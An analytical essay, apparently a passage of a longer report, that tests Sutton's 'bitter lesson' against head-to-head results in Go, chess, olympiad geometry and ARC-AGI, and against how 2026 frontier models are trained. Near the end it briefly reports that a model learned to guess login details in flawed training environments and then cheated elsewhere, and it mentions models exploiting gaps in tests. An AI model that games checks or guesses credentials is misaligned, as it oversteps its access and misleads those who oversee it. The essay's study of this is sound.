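Sutton generalizes from speech, vision, chess and Go, and his argument starts from the falling cost of computing. He argues that researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, although far more becomes available over slightly longer than a typical project. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that this trend was faltering. Some chip designers were reporting that a single chip's computing power, which used to double in a year, might now take twenty years to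 double. Electricity use was also a limit, since a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts and a human brain needs 20. Sutton's premise has held up better than Brooks expected, as the computing power behind leading AI systems kept growing fast after 2019. But much of that growth came from companies buying more chips, and spending can't multiply indefinitely.

Sutton then claims that the methods that make the best use of extra computing power win in the end, and he names two, search and learning. Deep Blue won by search, and Harpy met DARPA's target in much the same way. These cases support Sutton's claim but not Karnofsky's forecast, which is supported only by cases where learning took over, such as speech recognition after the 1980s and computer vision after 2012.

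The most disputed premise is that building in human knowledge always helps at first, then stops helping and finally gets in the way. Brooks objects that people have never stopped building it in. The convolutional networks that won ImageNet scan the whole picture with the same small filters because their designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. People also choose each network's structure and label its training pictures, and Brooks calls ignoring that work "sleight of hand". He thinks that networks still have too little built in. One read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and he blames the mistake on its lack of a built-in grasp of colour.

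Brooks is right that human ingenuity moved elsewhere instead of disappearing, and his demand to count all the resources a system uses is fair. But these points barely weaken the forecast, which is about where a system's abilities come from. Convolutional networks have a built-in rule that filters should work the same way everywhere in an image, but they still have to learn what a dog looks like from labelled pictures. In 2020, researchers at Google tested image networks with much less of this built-in structure. These did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but better after training on 300 million pictures. The built-in knowledge helped only while data was scarce, which is the pattern Sutton describes.

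Sutton's last premise is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so people should build in only the methods for discovering them. XCON's rule book covered only computer parts, and its growth suggests how quickly written knowledge can expand. One objection is that the contents of minds may be too complex for people to write down but not for AI systems. In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Richard Sutton* what would happen once AI systems could do research themselves. Their numbers would grow with computing power, and millions of them could write specialised solutions by hand. Sutton doubted that this made sense, but said his own lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. Patel's scenario assumes AGI already exists, so it mostly concerns what comes after the first transformative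 AI. It would matter sooner if weaker systems could write and maintain millions of rules cheaply.

Sutton's sample is also a problem because he chose his fields in 2019, knowing how they had turned out. People often stop calling a program AI once its written rules work reliably, which removes successes of that kind from the list. His cases aren't independent either. IBM's work on speech led directly to its work on statistical translation, and researchers at the University of Toronto helped start the move to deep networks in both speech and vision. Because overlapping groups influenced the three fields, which also used the same new processors, they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be.

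### Sutton on language models

Many people see large language models as the latest proof of the lesson, because they improve with more computing. Sutton partly disagrees. In the interview with Patel, he accepted that the models use massive computation and that their skill with language had surprised him. But because they learn from what people have written, he also sees them as a way of building human knowledge into AI. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson.

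Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for that kind of learning, since it already gets some answers right, and pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute what follows from its assumptions, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves. He added that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". That is a strong claim to base on a few cases, and he admitted he was speculating when he said the reason was that researchers get locked into their first approach.

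Both of their positions fit the middle sense of trial-and-error training. If Sutton is right, current language models are a dead end, but the forecast still comes true, even in the narrow sense.

### Where written software still rules

In several important fields, learning has hardly displaced written programs. A *compiler* translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and people specify exactly what both languages mean. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a computer-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning, and the researchers found faults only in the parts of it that the proof did not cover.

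*Databases* also provide exact guarantees. If a bank moves £100 between two accounts, the database must record both the withdrawal and the deposit, or neither, even if the power fails halfway. A system that got this right 99.9% of the time would lose track of money in one of every thousand transfers.

In *flight control*, regulators expect a failure that would bring down an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show this by flying the aircraft and counting failures. Developers have to argue from the design, and the standard for airborne software requires them to trace critical code to written requirements. *Formal verification* goes further and proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 2009, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, did this for about 8,700 lines of code,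 and the work took roughly 20 person-years.

In all four fields, people can state exactly what a correct result is, and a nearly correct one is not good enough. Trained programs can still do best where the rules are exact, as they now do in chess. But a chess program only has to choose better moves than its opponent, whereas a compiler that usually preserves a program's meaning is broken. People also know workable procedures for compiling code and storing records, but they never had one for recognising a face.

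These fields do use learning where a mistake only wastes time or space. Google's engineers trained a network to decide when a compiler should copy a short piece of code into the places that use it. The program is correct either way, so a bad decision only makes it larger. Similarly, a trained model can search for a proof while a small hand-written checker tests whether the proof is valid. AI that transformed science would almost certainly depend on hand-written software of this sort. It is less clear that it would owe most of its abilities to that software, because good science is much harder to specify than a correct program or a valid proof.

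### Tasks without a clear score

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more computing have kept winning, but asks which problems this holds for. Sutton's examples were all easy to score, because a program won or lost a game, got a word right or wrong, or named the object in a picture. Even these scores leave things out. In an example from Harrington and colleagues, a transcript of "I was at home" that drops "at" and one that inserts "not" both count as one error in four words, though only the second could mislead a police investigation.

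Translation has no fully clear score, because a sentence can have many good translations. *North Small Translate* reports that established automatic measures no longer match human judgement well, so its developers use strong language models as judges. Translation still kept improving, largely because prediction training depends more on examples of good work than on a formula for grading it. The shift to learning can therefore extend somewhat beyond tasks with clear scores.

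Scientific research offers less to learn from, because papers mostly record the attempts that worked and it may take years to find out whether an idea was good. None of the fields above tested learning under those conditions, so their history doesn't show that learning would beat written rules in research. Such rules would also be hard to write, because people can't explain how to come up with promising research ideas if they can't say what makes an idea promising.

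## Direct tests of learned against hand-written systems

Speech recognition and translation moved from hand-written rules to learning over decades, while data, computers and scoring methods also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning. Direct tests remove some of that uncertainty by giving both kinds of system the same task at about the same time. The most informative tests replace one hand-written part of a system with a trained one and keep the rest the same.

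### Go

Hand-written Go programs never came close to the best human players. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody could find rules of thumb that worked well for Go, so programs had to learn them. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion. Its networks first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reward learning in games against themselves. A hand-written search used the networks to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions.

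AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play. Google DeepMind (2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. But AlphaGo Zero also had a newer type of network, so *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, also compares two networks of the same design. The one trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the one trained by self-play was beating it within a day of training.

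Both networks learned by trial and error in the middle sense, so this comparison is evidence about the narrow sense. Learning from scores worked better than learning from supplied answers in a game where a computer can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear.

AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on its hand-written search. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

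### Chess

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, where hand-written programs were already far better than people. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) matched it against Stockfish, a champion chess program, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Both programs searched through possible moves, but in different ways. Stockfish judged a position by adding up weighted, hand-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero used a neural network that gave a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

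AlphaZero trained by playing itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides. After each game, gradient descent moved the network's forecast of the result, v, towards the actual result, z, by reducing (z − v)². If the forecast for one side was 0.2 and that side won, the error was (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Gradient descent also shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search had favoured. AlphaZero is a standard example of reward learning, but it therefore learned partly from answers supplied by its own search, not purely from scores.

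AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match, a lead of about 100 Elo points. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its evaluation of each position must have been much better.

The conditions favoured AlphaZero in some ways. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games and another 64 to train the networks. In the first match, AlphaZero ran on four such chips, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. The fixed limit of one minute per move also prevented Stockfish from spending longer on critical moves. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a longer match, with more memory for Stockfish and normal time limits. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, a rating lead of about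 50 points, which was roughly half its lead in the first match.

Stockfish wasn't purely hand-written either, because its developers had set the weights partly by automatic tuning, which is trial and error in the middle sense.

Stockfish's developers ran a cleaner test in 2020, when they replaced the hand-written evaluation with a small trained network but kept the search and the ordinary processors. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 Elo points in a test of 60,000 very fast games. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* puts the new version at half the speed of the old one, so more accurate evaluation more than made up for a shallower search. Stockfish 12, the release that included the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, though some of that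 gain came from retuning the rest of the program. Stockfish 12 played about as well as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

Stockfish's network learned to reproduce evaluations that the existing program had reached by searching several moves ahead in millions of positions. It learned from answers supplied by a largely hand-written program, not from playing, so this case supports the middle sense but not the narrow one.

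In August 2020 the developers brought back the hand-written evaluation, but only for positions where one side had much more material, and *Stockfish NNUE* records a further gain of about 20 points. Better networks, some trained with help from the Leela team, later made the hand-written evaluation unnecessary, and the developers removed it in 2024. This is the pattern Sutton describes in *The Bitter Lesson*, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and later stops helping. But people still write Stockfish's search, so the program remains a hybrid.

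### Olympiad geometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in mathematics. Its system, AlphaGeometry, combines a hand-written deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies rules of geometry to the known facts about a diagram until it proves the claim or can derive no new facts. Many olympiad problems also need an extra point, such as the midpoint of a side, and there are infinitely many points to choose from. When the engine can derive nothing more, the language model suggests a point and the engine tries again.

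The researchers tested ten methods on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The most useful comparisons are these:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general language model, alone | 0 |
| Wu's method, which turns geometry into algebra | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with extra points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
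| Engine with the specially trained model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

The last two rows show the effect of the trained model. Both systems use the same engine and had similar computing power, but the one with the trained model solved seven more problems than the one with hand-written rules. The gap was smaller on a larger set of 231 problems, many of them easier, where the system with the trained model solved 98.7% and the one with hand-written rules solved 92.2%.

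AlphaGeometry's hand-written engine worked out the consequences of nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, which yielded 100 million different theorems with proofs. The model was trained to predict the text of these proofs, with extra training on the 9% that needed an added point. It was given no human proofs. The model therefore learned from the engine's output, much as Stockfish's network learned from the output of its hand-written part.

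AlphaGeometry's engine could solve 14 problems without the model, 56% as many as the whole system solved. Judging by where the system's abilities came from, it is therefore hard to call AlphaGeometry "mostly" a product of trial and error, even though training the model took a great deal of computing.

The hand-written systems were also stronger than the table suggests. Later in 2024, researchers led by Shiven Sinha ran Wu's method again and solved 15 of the problems. They solved 21 when they combined it with older deduction methods. That cut the trained system's lead to four problems, in a test with only 30.

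Google DeepMind then improved both parts. The Decoder's *AlphaGeometry2* reports that the next version solved 84% of 50 olympiad geometry problems, up from 54%. For the 2024 olympiad, the company paired AlphaGeometry2 with AlphaProof, which learns from rewards and uses a program that checks proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* says that experts first translated the non-geometry problems into a formal language by hand. The two systems solved four of the six problems, which is silver-medal standard.

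In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They worked in ordinary language, without a geometry engine or a human to translate the problems into formal language. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's general model GPT-5.6 Sol later solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open question about networks of points and lines that dates from the 1970s. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

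These later results show that mathematics at this level doesn't require a specialised engine like the one that did all of AlphaGeometry's deduction. They aren't head-to-head tests, because no hand-written system attempted the same problems with similar resources.

### What reward learning adds

General language models get their abilities from both prediction training and reward learning, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-known attempt to see what reward learning contributes. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained only by prediction and gave it problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a set format, and gave it no worked solutions. The model's single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

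The starting model had already been trained on a vast amount of mathematics, so the test doesn't show that reward learning alone could have produced these abilities. It also doesn't show whether reward learning taught the model new ways to reason or made it use existing ones more reliably.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions by giving them many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. As an invented example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt on each of two problems, while its reward-trained version has an 80% chance on one and no chance on the other. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of success is 40% for the trained version and 2% for the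 base model. With 200 attempts, it is 50% for the trained version and 98% for the base model.

The study found this kind of reversal across several families of models. Reward-trained models did better when both had few attempts, but base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. The study concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training had made some problems harder to solve.

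One weakness of this method is that a model given many attempts can succeed by guessing. Answers in the American contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Luck can't explain everything, because the study found similar reversals in programming, where it is very hard to pass the tests by chance. A deeper problem is that the meaning of "already present" is unclear. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in one sense every proof is already present even in an untrained network. A model that produces the right argument once in a million attempts, and can't distinguish it from the wrong ones, doesn't have the ability in any useful sense.

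*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit comes from how developers usually apply reward learning. A model can't learn from problems it never solves, so the paper proposes a curriculum that leads up to them, and reports that this can extend what the model can solve. Self-play provides a similar curriculum automatically. AlphaZero began with random moves, but its opponent was always at its own level, so it didn't have to beat a strong player before it could learn anything.

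This evidence suggests that ordinary reward learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, but can also add new ones when the tasks are arranged well. The dispute affects how much of a model's ability should count as coming from reward learning, so it matters for the narrow sense of trial and error but not for the middle sense, which includes both kinds of training.

### Learning the learning rule

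Even the most thoroughly trained systems usually rely on a hand-written rule for adjusting themselves after a reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) replaced this rule with a neural network. Many programs learned to play games using the network, and gradient descent adjusted the network so that programs using it would score higher.

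The resulting rule beat all existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari video games. It had an advantage there because the search had used the same games, but it also beat several leading methods on tests the search had not used. The rule worked partly by having programs predict things its designers had not specified, such as when a large reward was coming.

People still designed the search that found the rule, and the competing methods were also learning methods, so the result doesn't test learned solutions against hand-written ones. But it suggests that trial and error could take over some of the design work that Brooks, in his reply to Sutton, complained people overlook.

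### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles offer a rare recent comparison between trained models and a search over readable programs. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so developers can't write the rules down in advance.

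Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It evolves short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors for basic ideas. This search is trial and error only in the broad sense. The table compares AlexNot with trained systems on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The figures come from Case and Danger, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Faisal, Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, and ARC Prize's *Results*. The figures cover different sets of puzzles, so only large differences mean much.

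| System | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, 2026 | Program search without a neural network | 13.3% |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | Neural network | 24.0% |
| AlexNot combined with that winner | Hybrid | 31.5% |
| Small model trained from scratch, 2026 | Neural network | 35.7% |
| Frieder's contest entry, 2026 | Language model that writes and tests programs | 87.2% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | General trained model | 95.8% |

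AlexNot used far less computing power than its rivals. It cost $0.000035 per puzzle, while the 2025 winner cost about $0.20, more than 5,000 times as much. But more computing power might not help this kind of search much. If a program could use any of 100 operations at each step, each extra step would multiply the number of possible programs by 100, so 5,000 times the computing power would extend a blind search by fewer than two steps. A trained model helps by suggesting which programs are worth trying.

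The test was also biased against program search. When the organisers designed ARC-AGI-2, they removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. AlexNot was also a two-person project, while large companies built the models at the top of the table. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how far program search could go with comparable effort, although combining it with a network clearly helped.

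ARC-AGI-3, launched in 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no stated rules or goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of them. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found that the test software was discarding the model's reasoning between moves, and that keeping this reasoning and condensing long histories tripled the score.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues required a model to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan, without changing the model's parameters. This raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result.

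By September, a newer model needed much less direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had made up. Written rules were still useful. In July, people had to design a procedure to make a model write them, but the newer model did something similar without being asked.

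### Clear scores and unequal sides

Like Sutton's examples, nearly all of these tasks are easy to score. That is hard to avoid, because a direct test needs a way to pick a winner. The 2025 olympiad results are a partial exception because people graded the proofs, but the graders had an official marking scheme.

The inequality in computing power matters less for the forecast than it would for a scientific comparison. If learned systems win partly because they can use more computing power, that is a reason to expect developers of transformative AI to choose them. Unequal effort is a bigger problem, because many of these tests were run by companies that had already invested in learning and had little reason to spend as much on the alternatives or to publish defeats. Stockfish is the best evidence against this objection, since its developers had spent years refining the hand-written evaluation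 before a trained network beat it.

In Go, chess and geometry, every winning system combined learned and hand-written parts. The general models that followed in mathematics relied much less on hand-written parts, while the best ARC-AGI-3 results still depended on software that managed the model's memory. The parts that people stopped writing were mostly those that contained knowledge of the subject, such as how to value a pawn structure or when to add a point to a diagram. General procedures for searching, checking and managing memory lasted longer. If transformative AI follows this pattern, it will contain important hand-written software, but most of its knowledge about the world will come from training.

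The tests best support the middle sense of trial and error, since every winner in Go, chess and geometry included a part that learned by repeated adjustment. Support for the narrow sense comes mainly from Go and chess, where a computer can generate unlimited practice games and determine each result with certainty. Stockfish's first network and AlphaGeometry's model both learned from supplied answers instead. Widening the definition to the broad sense makes little difference here, because program search without a trained model did worse than every trained system in the ARC-AGI-2 comparison.

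## How the strongest AI systems are built in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build their leading models in much the same three stages. They train a large neural network to predict text and other data, then train it on examples of good answers, and finally use reward learning. All three stages are trial and error in the middle sense, but only reward learning is in the narrow sense.

The companies publish few details about training. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers it in less than a page. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in that part of the card for its successor, released in November (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish much longer technical reports on models that anyone can download. Their 2025 reports describe models weaker than the best of 2026, but the training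 steps match those the American companies list.

### Predicting text

Before training starts, people choose the network's architecture, which is how many units it has and how they connect. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, most of them in sub-networks called experts. Each layer with experts has 384 of them. A small trained component selects eight for every token (a word or part of a word), so each token uses only about 32 billion parameters. People chose the numbers 384 and eight, but training determined what each expert does and which tokens it receives.

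Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and over a billion images for the model, which was released in September 2026. Some of the data came from OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already trained those models with reward learning, so a new model that learns to predict their output picks up some of what reward learning taught them. That makes it harder to say how much of Astra's ability comes from prediction and how much from reward learning.

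### Imitating good answers

A network trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on requests paired with good responses, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* calls "instruction tuning" data. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real-world office work. This is still prediction training, because the network learns by predicting the next token of carefully chosen text.

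Models now produce many of the training examples themselves. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Roughly 600,000 of them were reasoning problems with solutions written by an earlier version of the model, and DeepSeek kept only the solutions that passed a check.

Alibaba compared reward learning with imitation, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter network each time. Reward learning took 17,920 hours of processor time and reached 67.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Imitation, in which the small model wrote answers and learned to match a larger Qwen model's probabilities for every token, took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4%. Imitation requires a stronger model that already exists, so a company that wants to build the strongest model in the world can't rely on it alone.

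### Rewards from judges

Some qualities of an answer, such as tact, are hard for a program to check. For these, developers usually rely on the setup Cotra described, in which a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and the developers assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is 73%. Whenever somebody chooses B, gradient descent raises B's score relative to A's.

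Anthropic employs crowd workers for tasks such as choosing between answers, and it also relies on judgements by AI. Its staff wrote a "constitution", a long document about the values and priorities they want Claude to have. The company said in January 2026 that Claude uses this document to write training examples and rank possible responses. Moonshot's K2 similarly compares its own answers against written criteria on tasks like creative writing.

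### Rewards from automatic checks

Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to score, because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one or run code against a set of tests. DeepSeek's method, which several other companies adopted, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the average.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers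 look for problems of medium difficulty.

A few thousand problems can be enough for reward learning. Alibaba used 3,995 for this stage of Qwen3, and the largest model's score on the 2024 mathematics examination rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The model must already have known most of the mathematics it needed, which fits the view that reward learning often makes existing abilities more reliable.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models also use reward learning to learn to reason at length before they answer, including how to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions reward learning that uses theorem-proving data and a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. The company combined scores with supplied solutions even for mathematics, where scoring is easy.

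### Simulated workplaces

Developers also want models that can carry out long tasks, such as repairing a program or updating a company's records. To train them, developers build simulated workplaces, usually called environments, which contain a task, the tools for it and a way to score the result. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. For K2, Moonshot had models invent more than 20,000 software tools, then simulated sessions in which an AI agent used them and kept the successful sessions as examples to imitate. Such simulations can therefore supply scores for reward learning or text for prediction training.

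This work is becoming expensive. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits part of the model's skill at office work to "targeted training for professional environments".

A badly built training environment can reinforce the wrong behaviour. While training Fable 5.1 to use a computer, Anthropic found that some environments accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. The model then cheated in related ways in environments kept out of training. Anthropic checked all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. This is close to the danger Karnofsky described, in which training favours whatever earns good marks, though here the error came from a flawed environment rather than a person's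 judgement.

### Reward learning's share of computing power

Until late 2024, reward learning accounted for a very small share of the computing power used to train leading language models. That share then grew quickly, but there are few reliable figures.

| Model | Reward learning compared with prediction training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | About 1% | An outside guess |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 5% | Processor hours that DeepSeek published |
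| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | About 10% | An outside guess |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | About 100% | A chart from xAI's launch presentation |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | More than 10% | DeepSeek's report, for all training after prediction |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 comes from dividing 147,000 processor hours by the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used to train the model R1 started from. It covers the final training runs and leaves out failed experiments. The philosopher Toby Ord offered the two outside guesses as illustrations. If the chart for Grok 4 is accurate, reward learning made up half of that model's total training, and the other models' shares were far lower.

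OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. That number doesn't show how much of the processors' time went to reward learning. Reward learning may well take more than half of the computing power at some companies by now, but there is too little evidence to assume this is true of the whole industry.

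### Whether reward learning gives poor returns

Ord argued in October 2025 that reward learning could not keep growing like this. He used two charts of scores on a mathematics contest that OpenAI had published with o1. Letting the model write 100 times as much reasoning per problem raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reward learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reward learning. Combining this with earlier estimates of the benefit of longer reasoning, Ord concluded that reward learning would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT model to the next between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Each of those steps took about 100 times as much prediction training as the one before.

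This is partly because reward learning provides little information, since the network may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single score. Ord estimated that reward learning provides less than one ten-thousandth as much information as prediction training for the same amount of computing.

On this account, reward learning could at first be scaled up with little extra computing power only because it started so small. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the computing power used for prediction training adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reward learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord expected one more jump at most before the computing power required became prohibitive, and thought later gains from computing power would come mainly from letting models reason for longer.

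*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies set common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out everything a model gains from reward learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists the loss of four OpenAI models, where lower is better, and their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability.

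| Model | Loss after prediction training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o at predicting text and scored 10 points higher on the index. o1 was no better than GPT-4o at predicting text but scored 15.5 points higher than it, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1. So between 2024 and 2025, reward learning and longer reasoning together raised scores more than a large improvement in prediction training did. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were also nearly equal at predicting text, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

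This is consistent with Ord's view that reward learning helped mostly by teaching models to use longer reasoning, because the index doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer reasoning. But the figures make it less likely that reward learning was a minor addition to models that prediction training had already made capable.

His extrapolation also assumes that the method stays the same. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, an October 2025 paper based on more than 400,000 processor hours of experiments, found that scores rise along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling that differs between methods. The small gains that o1's method got from extra compute therefore needn't carry over to its successors, although every curve in the paper eventually flattens.

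Progress has not slowed as one might have expected from Ord's argument. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, compared with 22.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits years of research on both prediction training and reward learning, so the higher score doesn't show that reward learning became more efficient. Ord's claim was only about the gains from more computing power, and this improvement could have come from better methods.

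### Better algorithms

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A common estimate of this number is six times the parameters in use times the training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek-R1 was built on, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴. Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ is only about 30 times higher, although the Claude models are far more capable. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

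"Better algorithms" nearly always means better ways to train a network, such as a better way to filter the training text, a network design that learns faster, a more stable rule for updating the parameters or a more useful set of practice tasks. It rarely means that people have worked out how to think and written it down, which would count against trial and error. If a new update rule reaches the same loss with half the computing power, that is a twofold algorithmic improvement, but everything the network can do still comes from training.

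Giving human ingenuity so much credit fits poorly with Sutton's lesson, but it conflicts much less with Karnofsky's forecast, because people apply that ingenuity to training.

### Cotra's recipe from 2022

In 2022, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* described how a company might develop transformative AI using a method she called "human feedback on diverse tasks". The company trains one large network to predict and imitate, then uses reward learning to make it good at many kinds of difficult work, such as software development and forecasting. The network sees a computer screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. The rewards come from human judgements and other measures of performance.

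Companies now do most of this. They build one general model instead of a separate system for each job, train it in roughly that order, and train it on ordinary computer work. Astra can operate software through the screen, and OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on a demanding test of such tasks.

Human feedback was less central than the name suggests. Automatic checks drove much of the progress in mathematics and programming, and models now judge many of the answers that people used to judge. Cotra's definition allows for both, so she was mistaken more in emphasis than in substance. The change affects her argument about danger, which relied heavily on people rewarding what looks good to them. Flattery doesn't work on a test suite, but a model can still exploit gaps in the tests, as the guessed login details show.

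Cotra also assumed, for the sake of argument, that this recipe would be enough to produce transformative AI. The models of 2026 make that assumption more plausible than it was in 2022, but none has yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

### What people still write

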